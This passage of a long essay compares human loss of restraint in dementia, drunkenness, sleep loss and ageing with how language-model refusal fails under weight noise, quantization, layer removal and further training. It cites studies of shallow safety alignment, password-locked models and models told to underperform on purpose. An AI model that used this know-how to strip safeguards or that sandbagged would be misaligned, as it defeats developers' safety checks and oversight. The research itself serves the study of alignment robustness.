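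The patients were slower to stop. A brain scanner also measured GABA and glutamate, two chemicals that nerve cells use to signal one another. The patients had less GABA than healthy people in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region on the side of the frontal lobe, but a normal amount in the visual cortex at the back of the brain. Patients with less GABA or glutamate in the frontal region took longer to stop. The scanner measured only these two regions, so others may also matter.

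Santillo, Lundblad and colleagues looked more widely in *Grey and White Matter Clinico-Anatomical Correlates of Disinhibition in Neurodegenerative Disease* (2016), a study of 21 patients with the same two diseases. They used the Hayling test, in which the examiner reads out a sentence without its last word and the patient has to finish it with a word that makes no sense. After "London is a very lively…", "banana" is right and "city" is wrong. To do well, the patient has to suppress the word that comes to mind first.

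| Median score | Healthy people | Behavioural variant | Progressive supranuclear palsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayling test errors | 4.5 | 23 | 7 |
| General cognitive test, out of 30 | 30 | 26 | 28 |

In the behavioural variant, errors of inhibition had risen fivefold while the general score had fallen by 4 points. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the loss of restraint and the loss of ability, because the two tests differ in difficulty. The general test is so easy that every healthy person scored 29 or 30, and someone could lose a good deal of ability before dropping a point. The Hayling test, which measures inhibition, is harder and registers smaller changes.

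Patients made more errors if their cortex was thinner in any of three places in the right half of the brain: the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes; the insula, folded beneath the surface; and the parahippocampal gyrus, deep in the temporal lobe and best known for its part in memory. Errors also rose with damage to nerve fibres connecting these regions. The disease had thinned the ventromedial cortex, the area that EVR lost, but this thinning made no detectable difference to errors.

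The study had 21 patients, so the missing correlation is weak evidence. Still, Santillo and colleagues point out that it agrees with studies of brain injuries, in which the ventromedial region seems to matter more for judging how good or bad an outcome would be than for stopping an action. That would fit EVR, who made bad decisions but was not especially impulsive. They conclude that inhibition depends on a network that spans the frontal and temporal lobes, and they question whether "prefrontal syndrome" is the right name for a failure of inhibition.

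In *Disinhibition in dementia related to reduced morphometric similarity of cognitive control network*, Jenkins, Heywood and colleagues (2024) asked whether disinhibition has the same basis in different diseases. They studied brain scans of 75 people with behavioural variant disease and 111 with dementia of the Alzheimer's type. For each of 360 regions of the cortex, they measured seven features, such as thickness and folding, and treated two regions as linked if their features were similar. They then calculated the *global efficiency* of particular networks. In its simplest version, this is the average score over all pairs of regions, where a directly linked pair scores 1, a pair two steps apart scores ½, and so on.

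In both diseases, patients with disinhibition had a less efficient *cognitive control network*, a set of frontal and parietal regions. The *salience network*, which picks out what is personally important, was less efficient in disinhibited patients with behavioural variant disease but more efficient in disinhibited patients with Alzheimer's. The cognitive control network finding is modest. Disinhibition accounted for about 3% of the variation in efficiency that other factors left unexplained, and the *p*-value of 0.016 would narrowly miss 0.0125, a strict threshold for a study that ran four such analyses.

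If the finding holds up, damage to the cognitive control network should weaken restraint and some capabilities together, because the network also supports planning and other demanding thought. That would explain why all of the Kolkata patients who took the tests had trouble with executive function. The abilities that outlast restraint in these patients, such as memory for events and copying a drawing, depend more on other parts of the brain.

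### Several failures under one name

The anatomy may look scattered because "disinhibition" covers several different problems. Magrath Guimet and colleagues call it an umbrella term and illustrate it with four scenes from patients' lives.

| What the patient does | What the patient understands | What seems to have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stops strangers in public and asks about private matters | Does not realize that this is inappropriate | Knowledge of social rules |
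| Enters the women's restroom at work to see a colleague, and does it again after someone objects | Knows that it is wrong, but the knowledge carries no emotional weight | Sensitivity to signs of disapproval or punishment |
| Takes something from a shop without paying | Knows that it is wrong and feels guilty | Stopping an action, or weighing its cost |
| Gets up during an interview, changes the subject and keeps asking to leave | Understands the situation | Keeping up control over time |

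An observer using a checklist would record disinhibition in all four cases, but only the last two fit the idea of an impulse escaping weakened control. The first patient sees nothing wrong with the question, so there is no impulse to hold back.

The *semantic variant* of frontotemporal dementia provides evidence that losing knowledge can cause disinhibition. It mainly affects the front of the temporal lobes, and patients gradually forget what words mean and what things are. According to Magrath Guimet and colleagues, disinhibition is among its most frequent behavioural symptoms and appears early. In the *non-fluent variant*, which affects speech production and damages the frontal lobes more than the temporal ones, disinhibition is often milder and consists mostly of impulsiveness. If restraint depended only on the frontal lobes, disinhibition should be worse in the non-fluent variant.

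Magrath Guimet and colleagues explain this with a theory that separates two systems. One stores concepts, including concepts about how people should treat one another, and depends on the front of the temporal lobes. The other selects the concepts relevant at the moment, uses them to steer behaviour, and depends on frontal and parietal regions. Damage to either system can produce the same rude question. The researchers offer the match between scenes and brain regions as a conjecture, and few studies have tested it on individual patients.

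A larger series also suggests that the symptoms can occur separately. *Examining the language and behavioural profile in FTD and ALS-FTD* reports that, among roughly 180 patients with the behavioural variant, 83% had lost their sense of decorum, 63% behaved inappropriately in company and 40% were impulsive. So at least four in ten had lost decorum without becoming impulsive. Wiest adds that disinhibited sexual or aggressive behaviour usually follows lesions in the inner part of the temporal lobes, whereas utilization behaviour usually follows frontal damage.

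Some patients who seem to have lost restraint before ability have really lost one particular ability before the others, which complicates any claim that restraint fails first. A patient who no longer knows that a question is rude has lost knowledge, which is a capability, and behaves badly as a result. Similarly, a damaged language model might comply with a harmful request because it could no longer tell that the request was harmful.

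### When memory goes first

Typical Alzheimer's disease runs in the opposite order. It usually begins with poor memory for recent events, because its earliest serious damage is in and around the hippocampus, a structure in the inner temporal lobe that the brain needs to form new memories. Many patients are still polite and considerate when they can no longer remember a conversation from the same morning.

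Among the patients Jenkins and colleagues studied, carers reported disinhibition in 62 of the 75 with behavioural variant disease (83%) and 27 of the 111 with Alzheimer's-type dementia (24%). The researchers had added several Alzheimer's patients because they were disinhibited, so 24% is probably too high. But the behavioural variant group had more severe dementia overall, and the gap might be smaller at an equal stage of illness, though this would not come close to removing it.

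*Neuropsychological Assessment for Early Detection and Diagnosis of Dementia* describes distinguishing the behavioural variant from Alzheimer's disease as complex, partly because a significant share of people with the behavioural variant have impaired memory. Thinning in the parahippocampal gyrus, among other regions, was correlated with more Hayling errors. Alzheimer's disease damages this gyrus early, yet most patients with Alzheimer's-type dementia were not disinhibited, so damage there is evidently not enough by itself to cause disinhibition. It may have to coincide with damage elsewhere in the network, or the correlation may reflect how far the disease had spread.

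With EVR and the early behavioural variant, Alzheimer's disease completes a double dissociation. Social conduct can collapse in someone with a superior IQ and a good memory, while memory can fail in someone whose conduct is still sound. Restraint must therefore depend on partly different brain systems from the abilities that intelligence and memory tests measure, and either can fail first. In these diseases, the order depends on where the damage starts. Frontotemporal dementia damages regions that restraint relies on, so its early disinhibition doesn't show that restraint is fragile, just as forgetfulness in Alzheimer's patients doesn't show that memory is. Testing whether restraint is the weaker of the two would require an injury that affects the whole brain at once.

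## Alcohol, sleep loss and ageing

Alcohol, sleep loss and ageing come closer than a tumour or frontotemporal dementia to testing whether restraint is fragile by nature, because they act on the whole brain, much as random noise or rounding can act on an entire network. Alcohol, for example, reaches every part of the brain through the blood. If restraint is fragile by nature, all three should weaken it before they weaken other abilities.

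The parallel isn't exact, because none of the three affects every brain region equally. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (Choong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) describes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes, as particularly susceptible to lack of sleep and as the main support for inhibition. An early loss of restraint in tired people could therefore reflect where sleep loss does most harm. If restraint did not fail early despite this, that would be stronger evidence against the idea that it is fragile.

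### Timing a response that never happens

Most experiments measure inhibition with one of two tasks. In the *go/no-go task*, people see a series of letters and press a button as fast as they can for A, B, C or D but not for X. Because most letters require a press, pressing becomes a habit that people must suppress when they see an X. Experimenters count the presses on X. This count has the same weakness as a plain refusal rate, because someone who dozes off and presses nothing makes no mistakes on X.

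In the *stop-signal task*, which Murley and colleagues gave to patients, people must cancel the press they are preparing if a signal appears shortly after an arrow. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends showing the signal on a quarter of trials, so that people don't simply wait for it. After each successful stop, the program delays the next signal further, typically by 50 milliseconds, which makes stopping harder. It shows the next signal earlier after each failure, so people end up stopping about half the time.

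When a person stops successfully, there is no response to time, so researchers estimate the speed of stopping from a model of a race between two processes. The arrow starts one, which leads to a press, and the stop signal starts the other, which cancels the press. Whichever finishes first determines what the person does.

Suppose that someone completes 150 ordinary trials and 50 trials with a stop signal, and fails to stop on 23 of the 50, or 46%. According to the model, those presses were fast enough to beat the stopping process. The stopping process must therefore finish at about the moment by which 46% of ordinary presses have happened. Since 46% of 150 is 69, the researcher looks up the 69th fastest ordinary press, which might come 470 milliseconds after the arrow. If the stop signal appeared 240 milliseconds after the arrow on average, then

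stopping time = 470 − 240 = 230 milliseconds

A longer stopping time means poorer inhibition. Experimenters also measure how quickly the person responds on ordinary trials in the same session, so they can check whether a drug slows stopping more than it slows responding. But Verbruggen and colleagues warn that the calculation overestimates stopping time if people sometimes fail to react to the signal at all, so wandering attention can look like slow stopping.

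### Controlled doses of alcohol

In an experiment published in 1999, four groups of seven people drank 0.62 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, which is about three standard American drinks for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. A fifth group drank a placebo. Alcohol alone impaired inhibition, but caffeine, rewards for good performance, and the two combined each counteracted the impairment. The groups were very small, but if a reward can restore inhibition, the alcohol had not removed the ability to inhibit.

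Later results are mixed. *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition* reports that doses of 0.4 to 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight lengthened stopping time in several earlier experiments but not in all. Its own main finding is that alcohol impaired people's ability to hold back by choice more than their ability to stop on a signal.

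Whether alcohol appears to slow stopping can depend on what it is compared with. In *The effect of alcohol cue exposure and acute intoxication on inhibitory control*, 34 people did the stop-signal task after alcohol, after a placebo and in a control condition. They stopped more slowly after alcohol than after the placebo (*p* = 0.008), but no more slowly than in the control condition (*p* = 0.84). The drink accounted for about 9% of the variation in stopping time not explained by other factors.

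The two comparisons differ because people stopped faster after the placebo than in the control condition. They may have tried harder because they thought they had been drinking. If so, people who drink alcohol make the same effort, which hides part of the harm. Comparing alcohol with the placebo would then better measure its effect on the brain, while comparing it with the control condition would be closer to how drinkers actually behave.

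An exploratory analysis in *The acute effects of alcohol on state rumination in the laboratory* found no effect of alcohol. The table shows average stopping times in milliseconds.

| Drink | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 197 | 219 | +22 |
| Low dose of alcohol | 198 | 228 | +29 |
| High dose of alcohol | 221 | 232 | +11 |

Everyone became slower during the session, and the group that drank the most slowed the least. With about 26 people in each group and standard deviations of around 50 milliseconds, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. But a drug that reliably disabled inhibition before anything else should have produced a clearer pattern.

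Slower stopping alone would not show that inhibition fails first. *Alcohol-induced impairment of behavioral control* (2003) examines whether alcohol impairs inhibition specifically or information processing in general. In *Alcohol Affects Neuronal Substrates of Response Inhibition but Not of Perceptual Processing*, Nikolaou, Critchley and Duka (2013) separated stopping from one other function, perceiving the stop signal. They gave 39 social drinkers a placebo or 0.4 or 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, then scanned their brains during two versions of the task. Both versions used the same displays, but in one, people had to press the button even when the stop signal appeared. Alcohol changed the brain activity associated with stopping but not the activity associated with seeing the signal.

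That result favours a specific effect on inhibition, but perception is only one of the abilities to compare with inhibition. Working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, may be more closely involved. Finn, Justus and Mazas found in *Working memory, executive processes* that alcohol increased impulsivity more in people with a low working-memory capacity than in others. They suggest that alcohol reduces working memory's capacity to regulate inhibition. On that account, restraint weakens because a capability it depends on has weakened.

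### Alcohol myopia

A rival theory explains drunken behaviour without requiring any inhibitory system to fail. Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed in 1990 that alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most noticeable at the moment, an effect they called *alcohol myopia*. Someone who has been insulted in a bar has an obvious reason to throw a punch, and several reasons not to, such as the police and a job, that take some thought to bring to mind. A sober person considers both, while a drunk person attends mostly to the insult. *Alcohol Myopia Revisited* attributes uninhibited behaviour to attention going to cues that provoke an act instead of cues that discourage it.

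If alcohol disables inhibition, drunk people should take more risks whatever is around them, but if it narrows attention, a prominent warning should make them careful. MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000) used this difference to test the two theories in *Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use*. *What Alcohol Does to Your Mind* describes a test of this kind, in which people who had been drinking said they were less likely to take a sexual risk when they had "AIDS KILLS" stamped on their hand. It also describes an experiment in which drinkers were more nervous than sober people about a talk they were about to give.

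These results are hard to explain if alcohol simply removes restraint. However, people reported only what they intended to do, and holding an intention is easier than stopping an impulse. The results also don't rule out some damage to inhibition, since a strong enough reminder might compensate for it.

Myopia explains the stop-signal results less well. The signal appears in plain view when the person needs to stop, so narrowed attention should not hide it, yet alcohol slowed stopping in some of the experiments. In the study of 34 people, some signals appeared at the centre of the screen and others towards the edge. If alcohol literally narrowed the field of attention, it should have impaired stopping more when the signal was near the edge, but the researchers found no clear sign of this (*p* = 0.13).

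Both accounts are probably partly right. Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) apply the idea of short-sightedness to goals. A drinker may agree to perform on stage, for example, and then never practise once sober. A slower stopping process would not explain this poor judgement about the future. The evidence fits inhibition declining alongside attention and working memory better than it fits inhibition failing first.

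### Sleep loss and the dullest task

The evidence on sleep loss is much better, because researchers have tested many abilities under similar conditions. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, combined 70 articles in which healthy adults stayed awake for up to 48 hours. They expressed each result as an *effect size*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation:

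effect size = (average after sleep loss − average when rested) / standard deviation

They reversed the sign where necessary, so a negative number always means worse performance. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.76 means the average tired performance is worse than about 78% of rested ones. With an effect of −0.13, it is worse than about 55%.

| Ability | Effect on accuracy | Effect on speed |
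|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | −0.76 (lapses) | −0.73 |
| Working memory | −0.56 | −0.52 |
| Complex attention | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| Short-term memory (recall) | −0.38 | – |
| Processing speed | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Reasoning | −0.13 | – |

In a typical test of simple attention, people only have to watch for a signal and press a button whenever it appears. The reasoning tests cover logic puzzles and well-learned knowledge, and the small decline in reasoning could be due to chance. The decline was therefore largest on the least demanding task and smallest on one of the most demanding, which is nearly the reverse of what Jackson expected of an influence on the whole brain.

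The measured effect of sleep loss on inhibition is smaller than on simple attention and larger than on reasoning. Lim and Dinges group go/no-go tests with other tests of complex attention, such as choosing between two buttons. Choong and colleagues looked at inhibition alone, in 24 studies of 712 people who had gone without sleep or slept too little. They found an effect of −0.48 on both the go/no-go and the stop-signal task. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found no effect reduced the stop-signal figure to −0.36. The two analyses cover different studies, and Choong and colleagues include milder sleep loss, so small differences between their figures mean little.

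The tasks might also mismeasure inhibition in tired people. Part of the decline in attention comes from *microsleeps*, brief moments of sleep-like brain activity. A microsleep during an X in the go/no-go task looks like successful restraint, so the error count may understate the loss of inhibition. In the stop-signal task, a microsleep can make someone miss the signal, which inflates the measured stopping time. These errors would bias the two tasks in opposite directions, yet the results are nearly the same, so inhibition probably declines moderately.

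Earlier evidence suggested that the frontal lobes are especially vulnerable to sleep loss. Lim and Dinges describe an experiment in which young adults who stayed awake for 36 hours did worse on tests of inhibition, verbal fluency and memory for the order of events, but no worse at recognizing what they had seen before. Inhibition can therefore fail before recognition memory, though it does not seem to fail before the ability to keep watching a screen.

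Studies of milder sleep loss show a similar pattern. Wüst and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness*, found that a single short night impaired sustained attention but had no significant effect on inhibition, working memory or the speed of choosing. The European Sleep Research Society cautions that fewer studies had tested the more complex abilities, so a real effect on them would have been harder to detect. In one experiment, two hours of sleep or less slowed people down when they had to stop only part of a response, while four hours affected none of the measures.

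Someone who believes that the highest functions fail first could reply that a dull task can still depend on them. An interesting puzzle holds a person's attention by itself, whereas watching for a dot takes continuous effort, which may come from the frontal lobes. Lim and Dinges discuss a theory of this kind. It would support the claim that higher control is fragile, but not that inhibition fails first. Under this theory, the control that fails earliest keeps a person working at a task, and many capabilities need it as much as restraint does.

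### Slower to stop, or just slower

In 1988 the psychologists Lynn Hasher and Rose Zacks proposed that ageing weakens inhibition in particular. They argued that older people find it harder to ignore distractions and overcome habits, and that this explains much of their difficulty with memory, reasoning and searching for things. Their theory is a strong version of the idea that restraint fails first, because the loss of inhibition would be a cause of the other losses.

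The theory is hard to test because older people are slower at almost everything. Suppose that young adults take 600 milliseconds to name the colour of a patch and 800 to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The conflict slows them by 200 milliseconds. If older adults take one and a half times as long on both tasks, their times are 900 and 1,200 milliseconds, and the conflict slows them by 300. They seem to have an inhibition problem, although age has slowed both tasks by the same proportion.

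To deal with this, researchers plot older adults' average times against young adults' times across many experiments. If age slows easy and hard trials alike, all the points fall on one line. If age impairs inhibition more, the points for the hard trials fall on a separate line.

Results from 121 articles, analysed in this way, do not support a general inhibition deficit in older adults. A single line fit the results for the colour-naming Stroop task and for the flanker task, in which people respond to one item and ignore those beside it. The evidence for several other tasks was too weak to decide. Older adults showed a specific deficit only on the go/no-go and stop-signal tasks. These are the two tasks in which people must hold back an action, so they are the closest to restraint in a language model.

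Even that deficit has another possible explanation. Both tasks require people to keep two rules in mind, one for responding and one for not responding, and older people may have trouble with coordinating the rules rather than with inhibiting the action.

Other experiments support a decline in stopping with age. *Neurometabolic Correlates of Reactive and Proactive Motor Inhibition* tested 51 people and found longer stopping times in older adults than in young ones (*p* = 0.004). Ordinary response times did not differ significantly between the two groups, although at least one of the remaining measures came very close to significance (*p* = 0.052). *Specific but not general declines in attention and executive function with aging* also found less efficient stopping with age, including among 81 people whom the researchers tested a second time.

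Older people can partly make up for slower stopping by being careful. When a stop signal is likely, they slow down in advance about as much as young adults do. In *Age differences in sustained attention tasks*, Vallesi, Tronelli and colleagues combined studies of a tedious task in which people respond to nearly everything. They found that older adults pressed the button by mistake less often than young adults, and they attribute this to a more prudent strategy. Slower stopping therefore need not lead to less restrained behaviour.

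The general theory still has support. *Age-Related Differences in Neural Networks for Error Detection and Inhibitory Control* cites a large 2022 meta-analysis in which inhibition declined more than other executive functions in people aged 60 and over. In the preliminary study *Association between executive functions and COMT Val108/158Met polymorphism*, age had a large effect on inhibition, a medium effect on updating working memory and a small effect on switching between tasks. Guay, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and a meta-analysis of age-related differences in inhibitory control*, still describe flanker task results as inconsistent.

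Part of the disagreement may arise because "inhibition" is not one ability. Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) tested whether it is in *Should We Stop Thinking about Inhibition?*. In *Relationships between GABA + and Glx concentrations with age and inhibition*, healthy older people's scores on three inhibition tasks did not correlate significantly with one another, although one of the tasks was unreliable. Ashinoff et al. (2019), in *Delayed reactive distractor suppression*, cite evidence that age independently impairs the ability to stop movements and the ability to filter out distractions. If inhibition is more than one ability, a study that averages several tasks can find a large or a small decline depending on which tasks it includes.

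Ageing provides better evidence than alcohol or sleep loss that inhibition is lost early, but only for the ability to stop an action. Other forms of inhibition seem to decline no faster than ordinary responses do.

### Last in, first out

Brain scans also support the idea that the newest functions fail first. In 2014 Gwenaëlle Douaud and colleagues described a network of brain regions that mature late and deteriorate early, a pattern known as "last in, first out". *The effects of genetic and modifiable risk factors on brain regions* reports the same network in scans of 39,676 people from UK Biobank, a large British health database. Grey matter volume in the network fell increasingly fast with age, and age accounted for 30% of the differences between people.

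Other scanning studies have conflicting results. *White and Grey Matter Changes in the Language Network during Healthy Aging* found the same pattern on a smaller scale, in 36 people aged 55 to 79 and again in a second group of 20. A late-maturing language pathway had deteriorated more than two pathways that are present at birth. But *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers*, which covers nearly eight decades of life, found that the regions that mature first, mainly those that control movement and process the senses, also decline fastest. That study measured a marker of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, so different tissues may simply age in different orders.

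Even if the pattern holds for grey matter, it is weak evidence about inhibition. The UK Biobank study links the network mainly to carrying out actions, working memory and attention, and does not list inhibition among its functions. Grey matter can also shrink without a matching loss of performance. If the network's early decline affects behaviour, it should weaken demanding capabilities at least as much as restraint.

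## Why the order differs from case to case

No single order of failure holds across the experiments and the patients. The table lists the main cases.

| Damage | Evidence | What failed first | Measure of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting weights along a random direction | Peng and colleagues | Refusal before fluent writing; arithmetic before or after refusal | Refusal phrases |
| Random noise in the weights | Chen and colleagues | Coding in Llama and Qwen; refusal before knowledge in Mistral | Written refusals |
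| Noise in the activations | *Aligned but Fragile* | Nearly a tie in Llama; usefulness in Qwen | Classifier for harmful help; refusal phrases |
| Noise, model told to underperform | Tice and colleagues | Restraint | Rise in an ordinary test score |
| Noise, model with a password lock | Le and colleagues | Not the restraint | Rise in an ordinary test score |
| Simple rounding to 4 bits | Prosvirnin and colleagues | Refusal held | Grader of harmful help |
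| Rounding with AWQ or GPTQ | Kadadekar | Refusal in 7 of 11 versions, cause uncertain | Judge choosing between refusal and compliance |
| Removing layers | Dhoka and colleagues | Mathematics and function calling | Refusal phrases, unsafe and harmless prompts |
| Skipping layers | Li and Harris | Refusal | Automatic judge |
| Running looped layers fewer times | Azizi and colleagues | Refusal | Safety classifier, broken text removed |
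| Deleting scattered weights | Elluru and colleagues | No clear order | Separate counts of refusal, nonsense and compliance |
| Deleting scattered weights | Rath and Maliakkal | Restraint in Mistral; fluency in Gemma and Phi | Stereotyped answers |
| Deleting selected weights | Orgad and colleagues | Harmful ability or refusal, depending on the weights | Refusals and usefulness of harmful answers |
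| Frontotemporal dementia | Ghosh and colleagues | Social restraint before memory | Medical history |
| Frontal lobe surgery | Eslinger and Damasio | Conduct, with IQ and memory intact | Events in the patient's life |
| Alzheimer's disease | Jenkins and colleagues | Memory, usually | Carers' reports |
| Alcohol | Several laboratories | No clear order | Stop-signal task |
| Sleep loss | Lim and Dinges; Choong and colleagues | Sustained attention | Go/no-go and stop-signal tasks |
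| Ageing | Analysis of 121 articles | Stopping an action, but not other inhibition | Go/no-go and stop-signal tasks |

Refusal did not fail before mathematics when Dhoka and colleagues removed layers, so fragile restraints can't explain every case. Nor can the idea that restraints are easy, because refusal did not outlast mathematics in the looped models. A good explanation has to identify something that differs between the cases.

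### What the scoring can explain

Some of the disagreement comes from the last column. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models further on harmless tasks. Further training isn't damage, but it raises the same scoring problem. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer safety questions with a single letter or word too. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, which made a lack of capability look like a lack of safety. Even when the models wrote normal answers, scoring for harm and scoring for refusal could lead to different conclusions.

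Scoring doesn't explain every row, though. Restraint also failed first in two experiments that didn't count broken text as a failure of restraint. Azizi and colleagues removed broken text before they counted refusals in the looped models, and Tice and colleagues counted gibberish as a wrong answer when they added noise to models told to underperform.

### A restraint learned late and thinly

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known version of the idea that refusal is a thin layer over the model's other behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In harmful answers, the word probabilities of chat models differed most from those of their base models over the first few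 words.

Once a refusal has begun, a model needs little extra training to finish it, because a base model has already learned how apologies continue. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training affects the opening most. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the score of the correct next word in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. A word later in the apology may already have a probability of 0.95, so the push is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal at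 late positions shrinks towards zero as these probabilities approach 1. In two base Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening words. But the researchers count values of around 0.5 as high, and at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so training still affects later words, though less than the opening.

Damage could remove refusal but leave fluent writing intact by changing the opening word of a reply. The model has had little training in returning to a refusal after a different opening, so it may carry on with an answer. Kadadekar found that rounded models with weakened refusals opened those refusals in more varied ways, which fits this account.

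However, "shallow" here describes a position in the reply, and we can infer little from it about the weights. Training could make the opening word almost certain and store that preference redundantly. Shallowness alone also can't explain the differences between rows. With the same safety training each time, Llama-3.2-1B lost most of its refusals under GPTQ, gained refusals under another 4-bit format, and lost function calling before refusal when Dhoka and colleagues removed two layers.

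Newer training methods affect later parts of the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, averaged over three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding, and the training's effect spreads across that assessment. Adding equal noise to such a model and to an otherwise identical model trained conventionally would test whether affecting later parts of the reply protects refusal from damage.

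### Refusals that predate safety training

Refusal may begin before post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. If damage removed only what chat training had added, refusal would fall from 90% to 48%, a retention of 0.53. A fall to nearly zero would mean the damage had also removed refusal that the base model already had.

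In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the same direction in the activations controlled refusal before and after chat training, so the training had apparently strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1 7B, chat training seemed to add a new mechanism, although the base model also refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in short, blunt statements.

The 48% figure comes from only three models and a phrase detector, and base models respond strongly to small changes in the prompt. Developers may also have filtered the pretraining data of newer base models or added text written by chat assistants. Pythia 12B, an older model with well-documented training data, refused only 13% in a follow-up test. So some models learn refusal partly in pretraining, while others learn it mostly in later training, which is one reason to expect them to lose it at different points.

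### Forgetting through further training

A related argument is that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) compares a model to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so a disturbance should change the model's fit to a small dataset more than its fit to a large one. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as its post-training, so the theory, taken literally, implies that the model's fit to the post-training data would change about 130 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

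This theory describes a model disturbed by further training on a third dataset, whereas random noise contains no data and doesn't pull the model in any particular direction. The theory also doesn't distinguish refusal from other things taught in post-training, such as mathematics and coding.

The effect of model size also suggests that further training and random noise act on models differently. Ji and colleagues found that larger models revert more strongly under further training, while Chen and colleagues found that they tolerate more random noise.

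The most direct comparison of what models forget is *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, by Ung, Sun and colleagues at Meta (2024). They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a capability task, in both orders. The safety tasks were spotting toxic statements, answering questions without social bias, and responding gracefully to complaints about unsafe remarks. None measured refusal. The capability tasks were science and common-sense questions. All the datasets were the same size, so dataset size cannot explain the results.

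Across nine pairs of tasks, the model lost an average of 17.9 points on the safety task when it learned that task first, and 3.8 points on the capability task when it learned that one first. The largest losses were 46.85 and 16.87 points, respectively.

Correcting for guessing narrows the gap in some pairs. In one, accuracy at spotting toxic statements fell from 91.2% to 53.1%, while accuracy on yes/no common-sense questions fell from 61.1% to 51.8%. Guessing would score 50% on either test, so the model kept only 8% of its above-chance accuracy on safety and 16% on capability, losing nearly all of both. In the pair with the largest safety loss, a clear gap remains after the correction: the model kept about 28% on safety and 66% on capability.

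Ung and colleagues suggest that safety is easier to forget because training leaves the model in a sharper minimum, a point where the error rises steeply if the weights move. They found this for two of the three safety tasks. For a small move, the rise in error is at most

½ × steepest curvature × (distance moved)²

This limit describes the worst direction, but the damage from random noise depends mostly on the average curvature over all directions. Suppose a model has 1,000 directions, one with a curvature of 100 and the rest with 0.1. Moving a distance of 1 in the steep direction raises the error by 50, while moving the same distance in a random direction raises it by about 0.1 on average. Further training can follow a steep direction for many steps, but noise rarely moves far along it, so a skill that is easily forgotten during further training can still withstand noise.

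Further training does not always weaken safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then less common. Both of their 8-billion-weight models ended up about as safe as they had been at the start.

### Long tasks and narrow margins

Some tasks take more steps than others, which explains part of the pattern in the table. If steps fail independently, a damaged model that still gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only 36% of 20-step tasks. Refusal takes fewer steps than mathematics, so it is more likely to survive the damage, as it did in the models that lost whole layers.

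The pruned Llama-3.2-1B allows a rough check. With two layers removed, it kept 0.07 of its mathematics score. If a solution takes 20 steps, each step must have survived with a probability of about 0.88 (0.07^(1/20)). A refusal that took one step should then have kept 0.88 of its score, but the corrected figure was 0.39. The two results would agree only if the mathematics problems took fewer than three steps. Refusal was therefore more fragile than an average mathematics step, even though it kept more of its score than mathematics did overall.

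A single decision can be fragile if the model makes it by a narrow margin. Suppose that a model chooses between opening with "Sorry" and opening with "Sure", and let *m* be the difference between their scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The probability of "Sorry" is then

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

If the refusal word outscores "Sure" by 0.5 on one request and by 4 on another, its probabilities are 62% and 98%. Damage that shifts the scores by 1 towards "Sure" lowers these to 38% and 95%. A model that always writes the more likely word then complies with the first request but still refuses the second.

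The next table shows how often each behaviour survives, given its margin and number of steps. It assumes that damage adds an independent random shift, drawn from a bell curve, to each decision and that the model always picks the higher-scoring option.

| Standard deviation of the shift | Refusal, margin 0.5 | Refusal, margin 4 | 20-step task, margin 3 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
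| 1 | 69% | nearly 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 98% | 25% |

With a shift of 1, the model often loses refusals with a narrow margin but nearly always completes the task. Increasing the shift to 2, with nothing else changed, reverses the order, and the model fails the task more often than it loses those refusals. Refusals with a wide margin fail less often than the task at both levels of damage.

Random shifts should also make a model refuse some requests that it was only slightly more likely to answer than refuse. Li and colleagues saw this in Mistral 7B, which lost nine refusals and gained nine when they rounded it to 4 bits. A large net loss of refusals, like those Kadadekar reports for AWQ and GPTQ, requires shifts that are mostly towards compliance.

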